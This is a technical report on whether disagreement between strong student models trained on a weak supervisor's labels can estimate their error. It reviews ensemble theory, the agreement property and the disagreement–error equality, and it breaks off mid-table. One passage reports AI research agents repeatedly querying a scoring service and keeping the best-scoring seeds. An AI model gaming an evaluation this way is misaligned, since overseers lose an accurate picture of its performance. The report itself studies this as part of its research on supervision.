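# Disagreement between strong models trained on the same weak labels as an estimate of their error

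## What seed disagreement is and why one would measure it

Seed disagreement is the share of questions on which two copies of a machine-learning model give different answers, where the copies differ only in the random choices made during training. Measuring it doesn't require correct answers, so it could be used to estimate how often a model is wrong when nobody has them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the disagreement rate nearly matches the error rate for common image classifiers. It is less clear that the estimate works when every copy is trained on labels from the same error-prone model, because copies that learn the same mistake will agree on a wrong answer.

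A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on example inputs are close to the labels, which are the answers it should give. Held-out data are other questions, usually from the same source, that are not used in training. The test error is the fraction of held-out questions the network gets wrong, so computing it requires the right answer to each of them.

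### A student without an answer key

The case this report covers comes from research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A person cannot reliably check a million lines of complicated code, so people's labels for such work will contain errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) created a small-scale version of this problem by replacing the human with a less capable model. They trained a small language model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers and had it label a new set of questions. They then trained a much larger model, the strong student, on these weak labels.

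The students usually did better than their supervisors. To measure how much better, Burns and colleagues also trained the large model on correct answers and treated its accuracy as a ceiling. For example, if the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap on standard language tasks when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. Later methods recover more in some settings, but *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between weakly supervised students and models trained on correct labels. The student's error is therefore neither zero nor known in advance, so anyone who wants to use the student has to estimate it.

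In these experiments the researchers could measure the error because they had kept the correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they would have no correct answers for tasks beyond human evaluation. This would matter during training as well as in the final evaluation. On their language tasks, students often got worse late in training as they began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping each run at the best moment according to the correct answers recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping according to the weak labels, and 15 more than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call using the correct answers this way cheating, since they would not be available in the real problem.

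More recent work depends even more on having the correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents invent training methods for a student of 4 billion parameters and a supervisor of half a billion. The agents recovered 97 percent of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences, whereas two of the human researchers had recovered 23 percent after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents never saw the correct labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a remote service that scored them against those labels. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Without the scores, they could not have told which methods or seeds worked best.

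Testing the student against the supervisor's own labels on held-out questions measures how well it imitates the supervisor, not how often it is right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would match 70 percent of the supervisor's labels, while a student that copied every label, including the mistakes, would match 100 percent and score higher despite being less accurate.

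How much a student is likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. A systematic error follows a pattern in the input, so a student can learn it. For example, a supervisor that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might mark every review containing the word "not" as negative. It would mislabel "not a dull minute", and a student could learn the rule from its labels. A supervisor that guesses at random on hard reviews also makes mistakes, but they follow no pattern that a student could learn. Burns and colleagues warn that students may imitate systematic errors, and experiments from 2023 to 2025 found that strong students do copy some of their supervisor's mistakes.

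Burns and colleagues end their paper with open problems, including whether one can reliably estimate a student's error without any labels. Seed disagreement is one candidate for such an estimate.

### What changes from copy to copy

Training a network involves random choices, which a computer generates from a starting number called the seed. Training again with the same seed produces the same network if the software is otherwise deterministic. Changing the seed produces a somewhat different network.

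Copies of a strong student share the pretrained model that training starts from, the questions, and the weak labels. Three things can vary between copies: the order of the training examples, the starting values of any weights the researcher adds to the pretrained model (such as a new output layer), and the parts of the network that dropout randomly switches off at each training step. Jiang and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order, separately and together, and in some experiments the training data as well. In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, a plain-language account of the same work, Jiang and Baek (2022) mention dropout as another source of variation that they did not study.

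How much a seed can change depends on the training setup. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues started their new output layer from the pretrained model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1" instead of random numbers, so a new seed would not change that layer's starting point. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), the seed sets the data order and the starting values of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. Three runs that trained the same configuration to reason in Greek, with only the seed changed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 test items. The two runs with nearly equal scores may still have missed different items, so one compares answers as well as scores.

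Jiang and Baek's procedure is to train the model twice on the same data with different seeds, run both copies on new unlabeled questions, and count how often their answers differ. With 1,000 questions and a true disagreement rate of 8 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points from the random choice of questions, so the measurement is fairly precise. With more than two copies, one averages the rate over all pairs.

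*Effective Proxy for Human Labeling* (2023) describes a use of this idea in commercial language processing: training keyphrase-extraction models from several seeds and using their agreement to predict their accuracy on data without human labels. Calibrating the prediction requires fitting a straight line to pairs of agreement and accuracy from a labeled test set, which the supervisor of a much stronger student may not have.

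### Vote shares and the two-answer formula

Write $h$ and $h'$ for two copies trained from independently chosen seeds, $x$ for a held-out question and $y$ for its correct answer. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the test error of one copy and the disagreement of the pair are

$$\text{error}(h) = P[h(x) \neq y], \qquad \text{disagreement}(h,h') = P[h(x) \neq h'(x)],$$

where the probability is over the draw of a question. The correct answer $y$ appears only in the first formula.

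To see how the two are related, fix a single question and let the seed vary instead. The vote share $v_k(x)$ is the fraction of all possible seeds whose model gives answer $k$ to question $x$. A copy with a random seed is wrong with probability $1 - v_y(x)$. Two copies both give answer $k$ with probability $v_k(x)^2$, since their seeds are independent, and so they disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_k v_k(x)^2.$$

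Say a question has three possible answers with vote shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two copies disagree on it with probability $1 - (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46$, whichever answer is right. The expected error is 0.3 if the first answer is right, 0.8 if the second is, and 0.9 if the third is.

When a question has only two possible answers, the expected error is $p$, the fraction of seeds whose model answers wrongly. Two copies disagree when one is right and the other wrong. The chance that the first is wrong and the second right is $p(1-p)$, and the reverse is equally likely, so the expected disagreement is $2p(1-p)$. Madani, Pennock and Flake derived this formula in *Co-Validation* (2004) for models trained on different samples of data, and the algebra is the same for seeds.

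| Fraction of seeds that answer wrongly, $p$ | Expected error | Expected disagreement, $2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The right-hand column is symmetric, so a question that nearly every seed gets right produces as much disagreement as one that nearly every seed gets wrong. Disagreement and error are both zero at $p = 0$. Disagreement overstates the error when $0 < p < 0.5$ and understates it when $p > 0.5$.

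On a whole test set these gaps can cancel, or not, depending on how the errors are spread over the questions. Take a student with an error of 10 percent on two-answer questions:

- If a tenth of the seeds are wrong on every question, disagreement is 18 percent.
- If the seeds split evenly on a fifth of the questions and are all right on the rest, disagreement is 10 percent, the same as the error.
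- If all seeds are wrong on the same tenth of the questions and right elsewhere, disagreement is zero.

A systematic error that every student learns produces the last pattern.

### A floor on the error and no ceiling

One relation between disagreement and error holds for any two models, however they were trained and however many answers a question allows. When two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Each disagreement therefore uses up at least one error, and counting over all questions gives

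$$\text{disagreement}(h,h') \leq \text{error}(h) + \text{error}(h').$$

The average error of two students is at least half their disagreement, so we can compute a lower bound on their error without knowing the correct answers. For example, if they differ on 8 percent of the questions, their average error is at least 4 percent.

The disagreement rate reaches its upper bound, the sum of the two models' error rates, when the models never err on the same question. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) gives an example of two models that are each 60 percent accurate and share only 20 percent of their predictions. They disagree on 80 percent of the questions, the sum of their two 40 percent error rates.

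Real copies tend to sit much closer to the other end. With two possible answers one can say by how much, because then exactly one model is wrong on each disagreement, and

$$\text{average error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{disagreement} + \text{share of questions on which both are wrong}.$$

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with different random seeds on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They used correct labels rather than a weak supervisor's. Averaged over the ten pairs, two copies gave the same answer on 94.78 percent of the questions and the same correct answer on 82.44 percent. Both were therefore wrong on 12.34 percent, and they differed on 5.22 percent. When two copies differ, exactly one is wrong, so the average error was 12.34 percent plus half of 5.22 percent, or 14.95 percent, which matches the reported average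 accuracy of 85.05 percent. Without the answer key, one could have inferred from the disagreement only that the average error was at least 2.6 percent, when it was almost six times that.

For two-answer questions Madani and colleagues prove a somewhat higher floor. Let $e$ be the error and $d$ the disagreement, each averaged over questions and seeds. Averaging $2p(1-p)$ over questions gives $d = 2(e - \overline{p^2})$, where the bar marks an average. Since the average of a square is at least the square of the average, $d \leq 2e(1-e)$, and solving for $e$ gives

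$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2} \;\leq\; e \;\leq\; \frac{1+\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

The improvement is small when disagreement is small. At $d = 0.08$ the floor moves from 4 percent to about 4.2.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the error, but it is about 96 percent at $d = 0.08$ and 100 percent at $d = 0$. One can often assume that a model does better than a coin flip, which rules out errors above 50 percent, but two students in perfect agreement could still have any error from zero to 50 percent. Madani and colleagues give the extreme example of a learning procedure that returns the same constant answer whatever it is trained on. Its copies never disagree, and their error is the share of questions on which that answer is wrong. Students that reproduced their supervisor perfectly would also never disagree, and they would have all of the supervisor's error.

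More unlabeled questions do not help, because any statistic computed from the copies' answers alone would be the same if the answer key were reversed. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for numerical predictions, with several weak supervisors and a student whose predictions are linear in its training labels. If the true values shift while the predictions stay fixed, every supervisor's error shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. Comparing the supervisors therefore shows how their errors differ but not the error they share. The paper constructs two situations with identical unlabeled data and predictions. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels lowers the mean squared error by 3 relative to that supervisor in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires some correct labels or an assumption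 about how the predictions relate to the true values.

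## 1995 to 2020: from disagreement as variance to disagreement as error

Researchers measured disagreement between networks long before anyone proposed that it might equal their error. In the early 1990s they often trained several networks, called an ensemble, for one task and averaged the predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby derived an exact relation between an ensemble's error, the errors of its members and the disagreement among them in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994, printed in 1995).

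### The spread of an ensemble

The networks in this case predict a number instead of choosing an answer. Let $f$ be the true value for some input, $V_1, \dots, V_N$ the predictions of the $N$ networks and $\bar V$ their average, which is the ensemble's prediction. Each network's distance from the true value has two parts:

$$V_i - f = (V_i - \bar V) + (\bar V - f).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products cancel when we average over the networks, because $\bar V - f$ is the same for all of them and the deviations $V_i - \bar V$ add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

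$$(\bar V - f)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (V_i - f)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (V_i - \bar V)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread around the ensemble's prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby call the spread "ambiguity".

Suppose the true value is 10 and three networks predict 9, 12 and 15. Their squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, which average to 10. The ensemble predicts the mean, 12, so its squared error is 4. The squared distances of the three predictions from 12 are 9, 0 and 9, so the spread, which is their average, is 6. The ensemble's error equals the average error minus the spread. If a shared mistake raises every prediction by 5, to 14, 17 and 20, the average squared error rises to 55 and the ensemble's to 49, but the spread is still 6.

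The spread doesn't depend on the true value $f$, so one can measure it on any number of unlabeled inputs. For the same reason, a mistake that all the networks share doesn't affect it. Because the ensemble's squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as the spread, but it can be much larger. Krogh and Vedelsby warn that a small spread need not mean low error, and that the members of a strongly biased ensemble will agree even on inputs outside the training set because they all compute similar functions.

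They therefore used labeled examples as well as the spread to estimate the error. In one experiment they trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 labeled examples, holding out a different set of examples from each network for testing. They used the held-out examples to estimate the members' average error, then subtracted the spread to estimate the ensemble's error. This estimate agreed well with the ensemble's measured error.

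They did use the spread alone to decide which example to label next. Starting with a single labeled example, they drew 800 random inputs at each step and added the one with the greatest spread to the training set. Ensembles trained this way had clearly lower error than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples. Choosing examples this way only requires the spread to be large where the error is large, while estimating the error also requires the spread to be the right size.

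### From predicted numbers to wrong answers

The decomposition also gives the formula for disagreement when a question has two possible answers. Let $p$ again be the fraction of models that answer wrongly. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the target is 0 and the average squared error is $p$. The models' average output is also $p$, so its squared error is $p^2$. The spread, or variance, of their answers is the difference, $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is half the expected disagreement, $2p(1-p)$.

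This works because the ensemble in the calculation outputs a vote share. Most classifier ensembles output the answer with the most votes, and the relation fails for them. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) show in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that when error is measured by counting wrong answers, the effect of disagreement on the ensemble depends on the correct labels. Suppose three classifiers split two to one on a yes-or-no question. If the two are right, the majority vote has an error of 0 and the members' average error is one third, so voting helps. If the two are wrong, the vote has an error of 1 and the average is two thirds, so voting hurts, even though the disagreement is the same.

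Madani and colleagues applied disagreement to classifiers in 2004. They assumed two possible answers, plentiful unlabeled data and two models trained on independent samples. Half the models' disagreement on a single question is then an unbiased estimate of the variance of the error on it.

Madani and colleagues also bound the variance of the overall error rate across training sets. The variance of an average is never more than the average of the variances, so the variance of the error rate is at most half of the disagreement. If two models disagree on 8 percent of the questions, the variance is at most 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The true figure will usually be far smaller, because a learning procedure would reach the limit only if every training set produced a model that was right on all the questions or wrong on all of them.

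A small variance means that retraining would give a similar error rate, which could still be high. Madani and colleagues found co-validation most effective in active learning, where the learner picks which examples to label, as in the square-wave experiment. The usual alternative, cross-validation, sets aside parts of the labeled data in turn for testing. It overestimates the error in active learning because the labeled examples are not a random sample. A learner that selects the examples it is least certain about, for instance, will collect unusually hard ones. Unlabeled data drawn at random don't have this problem.

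### Corrupted labels reappear in the predictions

The idea that disagreement could match the error, and not just bound it, came from work on how networks behave after fitting noisy labels. In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) randomly changed some of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-110 image classifier on half of the photographs and tested it on the other half. They claim that the classifier mislabels one class as another at the same rate as its training labels do.

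For example, they replaced 70 percent of the labels with wrong ones, spread evenly over the other nine classes. The claim implies that the network will give a new photograph its correct class about 30 percent of the time and each wrong class about 8 percent of the time. The measured rates were close to these. The network had reproduced only 58 percent of its training labels, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the random cropping and flipping of the photographs during training.

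In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) studied interpolating classifiers, which fit every training label. In an example from the extended abstract, 30 percent of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set are mislabeled "cat", and no other class is corrupted. A ResNet that fits all the labels will also call roughly 30 percent of new dogs cats, but its predictions for the other classes are unaffected.

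Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this holds for any group of inputs that a classifier of the same type could learn to recognize from the available data. Within such a group, they expect the classifier's answers on new inputs to have about the same frequencies as the labels, a property they call feature calibration. Test error alone would not reveal this pattern because it measures how often the classifier is wrong, but not on which inputs.

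More training data did not remove the effect in later experiments. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping a fraction of the training labels, then measured their error against correct labels. For networks that fit every training label, the plot of error against flip rate approached a line of slope one as the training set grew, so each additional percentage point of flipped labels added about one point of error. No theory explained this slope at the time.

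Networks trained with early stopping did much better. Their error on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 approached zero as the amount of data increased, even when many labels were wrong. Early stopping also helped the strong student models in Burns et al. Whether a model reproduces corrupted labels therefore depends on how long it is trained, and a result about interpolating classifiers need not apply to a student trained with early stopping.

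### The agreement property

The second conjecture of Nakkiran and Bansal concerns two interpolating classifiers of the same type, $f_1$ and $f_2$, trained on independent samples from the same source. The agreement property is

$$P[f_1(x) = f_2(x)] \approx P[f_1(x) = y],$$

where $x$ is a new question and $y$ its label. In other words, the two classifiers agree with each other about as often as one of them agrees with the label. Subtracting both sides from 1 turns this into a statement that disagreement roughly equals error.

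If two classifiers each have error $\epsilon$, their disagreement could be anything from 0 to $2\epsilon$. Jiang and colleagues recount that Nakkiran and Bansal found it close to $\epsilon$ for neural networks, kernel support vector machines and decision trees, across various training set sizes. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-18 networks trained on separate sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The average error was 34.1 percent, so the disagreement could have been anywhere from 0 to about 68 percent, and it averaged 35.4 percent. When the networks were trained on only 2,000 photographs and had errors as high as 50 to 60 percent, the two rates still typically differed by no more than about a tenth.

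For questions in $f_1$'s training sample, $S_1$, the link between agreement and accuracy follows from the definitions, without the conjecture. Since $f_1$ reproduces every label in $S_1$, the two classifiers agree on one of these questions exactly when $f_2$ gives its label. These questions are new to $f_2$, so if $f_2$ is right on 80 percent of new questions, the classifiers will agree on about 80 percent of $S_1$.

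Under the agreement property, the two classifiers also agree on about 80 percent of the questions in neither sample. This is not obvious, because $f_1$'s accuracy drops from 100 percent on $S_1$ to about 80 percent on new questions. If the classifiers erred independently and never gave the same wrong answer, they would agree on only 64 percent of new questions. In practice they make enough of the same mistakes to keep their agreement near 80 percent.

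Nakkiran and Bansal proved the property only for the 1-nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example, and only under assumptions about the data. The reason the property holds is easiest to see with noisy labels. Suppose that photographs of a certain kind are randomly labeled "dog" 70 percent of the time and "cat" 30 percent. With enough data, the nearest example in each classifier's training sample will be a photograph of the same kind. The new photograph's own label and the two classifiers' answers then behave like three independent draws with the same probabilities. Any two match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so agreement and accuracy are both 58 percent.

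For neural networks the property remained a conjecture with experimental support. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, later proved a related guarantee for training procedures whose output barely changes when one training example is replaced. For such a procedure, any measurement of the model that ranges from 0 to 1 has nearly the same average on training examples as on new ones. One such measurement is whether $f_1$ agrees with a separately trained $f_2$, so their agreement rate on $S_1$ must be nearly the same on new questions. But the guarantee also applies to accuracy, so it can't hold for the networks the conjecture is about, which fit every training label and still err on new questions. Without that perfect fit, the agreement on $S_1$ no longer has to equal $f_2$'s accuracy.

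The disagreement and error rates were close only because differences on individual questions nearly canceled over the test set. According to Jiang and colleagues, Nakkiran and Bansal found that a significant fraction of the questions had more disagreement than error and another had more error than disagreement. This rules out the simpler explanation that every question is either easy, so that all classifiers get it right, or so hard that they guess uniformly. If that were true, disagreement would equal error on every question. On a hard question with ten possible answers, for example, a guess is wrong 90 percent of the time and two guesses differ equally often.

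The agreement property concerns error against labels from the same source as the training labels, including any corruption. In the dog example, the classifiers disagree on 42 percent of the photographs, which is also their error against labels with the same kind of noise. If all the photographs show dogs, their true error is only 30 percent. Disagreement overstates the true error here because the corruption is random, whereas a weaker model's mistakes may follow a pattern that both classifiers learn.

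### Why the training samples had to be separate

The 1-nearest-neighbor classifier makes no random choices, apart from possible ties. Two copies trained on the same sample are therefore identical and never disagree, although each still mismatches 42 percent of the noisy labels in the example. The proof requires a second sample because it provides a second, independent draw of the label. The argument about $S_1$ also fails if $f_2$ trains on $S_1$, because both classifiers then fit all of its labels and agree on 100 percent of it, whatever their accuracy on new questions.

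Neural networks trained on the same sample with different seeds differ, but in 2020 it was unclear whether they differ enough for their disagreement to estimate their error. Both networks fit the same corrupted labels, so they would probably repeat many of the same mistakes on similar inputs. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) also reported that networks trained on the same data learn the examples in a similar order. If the same examples are difficult for both networks, their errors should overlap more than those of networks trained on separate data. Nakkiran and Bansal tested the agreement property only on networks trained on separate samples, though they examined some ensembles trained on a single dataset for another purpose.

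This requirement also made the property less useful for estimating error. Training the second classifier takes a second labeled sample, which could instead be used to test the first classifier directly. Two copies trained on the same sample would need only unlabeled questions in addition, but their agreement guarantees much less. *Task Discovery* (2022) proves that, for yes-or-no tasks, agreement between such copies gives a lower bound on their accuracy under the most favorable labeling of the test questions. High agreement therefore means that the copies would score well on some answer key, but not necessarily the correct one. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues tested experimentally whether the copies' disagreement would still track their error in practice.

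## 2021: the equality between disagreement and test error

Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in their experiments, two copies of a network trained on the same data disagreed with each other almost as often as they disagreed with the correct labels. They called the match between two copies' expected disagreement and their expected test error the generalization disagreement equality. It extends the agreement property, which concerned copies trained on separate data. They proved that the equality holds exactly if the copies' vote shares are calibrated, which roughly means that when 70 percent of copies give an answer, it is correct 70 percent of the time.

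### Two copies, one training set

Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). Jiang and colleagues varied five training settings, including network width, learning rate and whether to use data augmentation (randomly altering the training images). Each setting had two options, giving 32 possible combinations. For each combination they used, they trained two copies until both fit all or nearly all of the training labels, then compared the copies' answers on the test images.

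Some pairs of models differed only in their starting weights, and others only in the order of their training examples, which isolated each source of randomness. For comparison with the earlier work, other pairs trained on two non-overlapping halves of the data, with either the same or different starting weights.

Even the copies that shared all their training data disagreed often. Their test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement, so a disagreement rate of 10 percent corresponded to an error of 10 to 13 percent. For copies trained on separate halves, the error was typically between 0.9 and 1 times the disagreement. Sharing the data therefore made disagreement a somewhat worse estimate of error that tended to be too low.

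To measure the averages more precisely, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 copies of a single ResNet-18 configuration in each condition, using 10,000 training images.

| Dataset | What differs between copies | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
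| CIFAR-100 | Data and starting weights | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Starting weights | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Order of examples | 67.9% | 58.8% |

When the copies were trained on the same data, their disagreement was about 3 percentage points below test error on CIFAR-10 and about 9 points below on CIFAR-100. The results were similar whether the copies differed in their starting weights or in the order of the examples.

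Disagreement also tracked how error changed across combinations of training settings, partly because some combinations used data augmentation, which lowers error a lot. For pairs that differed only in the order of the examples on CIFAR-10, disagreement accounted for 94 percent of the variation in error across all combinations ($R^2 = 0.94$), but only 73 percent among those without augmentation. For pairs that differed in their starting weights, the figures were 98 and 92 percent. Disagreement is therefore less useful for choosing between two similar training methods than the overall correlation suggests.

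### Copies that share wrong answers

Convolutional networks of a different design gave similar results on CIFAR-10, but disagreement deviated more from test error for fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two matched again when Jiang and colleagues cut the MNIST training set to 2,000 examples.

The largest failures came when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. Jiang and colleagues trained five pairs of ResNet-50 networks on each kind of image and tested them on all four. The two networks in a pair trained on the same images but differed in their random choices. In one version, the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and only the new final layer had different starting weights.

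| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

These are results for the pretrained networks. The last three rows are the combinations that Jiang and colleagues single out as failures among the sixteen they tested. Disagreement was far too low in each, so the copies often gave the same wrong answer. Two copies agree either because both are right or because both give the same wrong answer. If $d$ is their disagreement and $e$ is their average error, they agree on $1 - d$ of the questions and are both right on at most $1 - e$, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least $e - d$. By this bound, the networks trained on photographs gave the same wrong answer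 on at least 46 percent of the cartoons.

Pretraining did not cause these failures. The pretrained networks often satisfied the equality better than networks that started from random weights, even though copies that start from the same pretrained weights might be expected to rely on the same features of an image and so disagree too rarely. When Jiang and colleagues trained randomly initialized networks on photographs and tested them on sketches, the error was 78.2 percent and the disagreement only 23.9 percent. Strong students are also pretrained, so the better results with pretraining are somewhat encouraging for them, although the networks in this experiment learned from correct labels.

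Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, looked for failures of the equality that did not depend on a change in the kind of image. They sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs by how blue they were, divided them into five equal groups, and compared copies on each group. Within these groups, error exceeded disagreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with about 5 on the full dataset. In the group with the largest gap, error was 41 percent and disagreement was 31 percent.

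They take these gaps as evidence that the equality fails on some of the groups. But the error was also much higher in every group than on the full dataset, and the gap hardly changed as a share of the error. Disagreement was about 75 to 85 percent of the error in the five groups and about 79 percent on the full dataset. The experiment shows that copies can share too many errors for the equality to hold on ordinary test data, but it doesn't clearly show that sorting by color made the problem worse.

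### Calibrated vote shares

The vote share $v_k(x)$ is the fraction of all possible seeds whose model gives answer $k$ to question $x$. Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of calibration, and both compare vote shares with how often the answers are correct.

Class-wise calibration applies to each answer separately. Take all the questions on which a fraction $q$ of the seeds answer $k$. Then $k$ must be the correct answer to a fraction $q$ of them:

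$$P[y = k \mid v_k(x) = q] = q \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } q.$$

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) illustrates calibration with the test images that 30 to 40 percent of networks classify as "cat". If the vote shares are calibrated, 30 to 40 percent of these images show cats.

Class-aggregated calibration pools the answers. Pair every question with each of its possible answers. Among all the pairs with vote share $q$, a fraction $q$ must be correct:

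$$\frac{\sum_k P[y = k,\; v_k(x) = q]}{\sum_k P[v_k(x) = q]} = q \quad \text{for every } q.$$

A question counts more than once in this fraction if several of its answers have the same vote share.

Class-wise calibration implies class-aggregated calibration, since a proportion that is right for every answer is also right for all of them together. The reverse is not true, because an answer that is correct too often can make up for one that is correct too rarely. Suppose that copies of a model sort 200 film reviews:

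- On 100 reviews, 80 percent of the seeds answer "positive". All 100 of these reviews are positive.
- On the other 100 reviews, 80 percent of the seeds answer "negative". Of these, 60 are negative and 40 are positive.

Class-wise calibration fails, because when "positive" has a vote share of 0.8 it is correct every time instead of 80 percent of the time. But there are 200 pairs of a review and an answer with a vote share of 0.8, and 160 of them are correct, which is exactly 80 percent. Of the 200 pairs with a vote share of 0.2, 40 are correct, or 20 percent. Class-aggregated calibration therefore holds. (Jiang and colleagues state that the two conditions are identical when there are only two answers, but this is true only if the two answers never have the same vote share on different questions.)

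The weaker condition also fits real networks better. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the relation between vote share and correctness was much more erratic for individual classes than for all classes together.

Both conditions concern the copies' vote shares, not the confidence of a single model. A classifier usually computes a probability for each possible answer and picks the most probable. Suppose that 70 of 100 copies classify a photograph as "cat" and 30 as "dog", and that every copy assigns a probability of 99 percent to its own answer. The vote share of "cat" is 0.7. If 70 percent of such photographs show cats, the vote shares are calibrated even though each copy is badly overconfident.

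Earlier studies had found that ensembles of networks tend to be well calibrated, while individual networks are usually overconfident. But these studies typically averaged the networks' probabilities instead of counting their votes, and looked only at the answer with the highest average. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the calibration of vote shares, using 100 copies of ResNet-18 in each condition, and found that the shares were close to calibrated in the class-aggregated sense.

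A single network with calibrated probabilities would satisfy a version of the equality on its own. If one drew two answers to each question at random according to its probabilities, they would differ as often as a single drawn answer would be wrong. This estimate would differ from seed disagreement, and it would depend on that one network being calibrated.

### The proof

The proof starts from the earlier formulas for error and disagreement on a single question, in which $v_y(x)$ is the vote share of the correct answer. Averaging them over questions gives

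$$\text{expected error} = 1 - E[v_y(x)], \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = 1 - E\Big[\sum_k v_k(x)^2\Big],$$

where $E$ is the average over questions. The two are equal if $E[v_y(x)]$ equals $E[\sum_k v_k(x)^2]$.

Each question forms a pair with each of its possible answers. Let $m(q)$ be the number of pairs with vote share $q$, divided by the number of questions, and let $c(q)$ be the number of those pairs in which the answer is correct, also divided by the number of questions.

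Each question appears in exactly one correct pair, and that pair's vote share is $v_y(x)$. Adding up the vote shares of the correct pairs gives

$$E[v_y(x)] = \sum_q q \, c(q).$$

To get the other average, add up the squared vote shares of all the pairs, whether correct or not:

$$E\Big[\sum_k v_k(x)^2\Big] = \sum_q q^2 \, m(q).$$

Class-aggregated calibration means that a fraction $q$ of the pairs with vote share $q$ are correct, or $c(q) = q \, m(q)$. Substituting this into the first sum turns it into the second:

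$$\sum_q q \, c(q) = \sum_q q \cdot q \, m(q) = \sum_q q^2 \, m(q).$$

The expected error therefore equals the expected disagreement. If the vote shares are continuous, integrals replace the sums, but the argument is the same.

The proof requires only that the seeds are independent and that the vote shares are calibrated on the test questions. The models need not be neural networks, the randomness can come from any source, and the test questions need not resemble the training questions.

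The original proof takes several pages. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reduced it to a few lines much like these. They also interpret disagreement as a prediction of error from the vote shares alone. If we treat each vote share as the probability that the answer is correct, the predicted accuracy of a random copy is $E[\sum_k v_k(x)^2]$, which is also the rate at which two copies agree. The predicted error therefore equals the disagreement rate, and the prediction is correct if the vote shares are calibrated.

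For questions with two possible answers, the average error is half the disagreement plus the share of questions that both copies get wrong. If disagreement equals error, that share must be half the error, so when one copy is wrong, the other must also be wrong half the time.

The errors of the RoBERTa-large copies that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on BoolQ overlapped much more than this. When one copy was wrong, another was also wrong about 83 percent of the time, so their disagreement rate was only about a third of their error rate. The equality can therefore fail badly for fine-tuned language models even when the training labels are correct.

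### A calibrated and a miscalibrated example

If 100 questions all have the vote shares from the earlier three-answer example (0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C), two copies disagree on each question with probability 0.46. The error depends on how often each answer is correct.

| Correct answer | Vote share | Expected error when it is correct | Questions, calibrated case | Questions, miscalibrated case |
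|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 | 40 |
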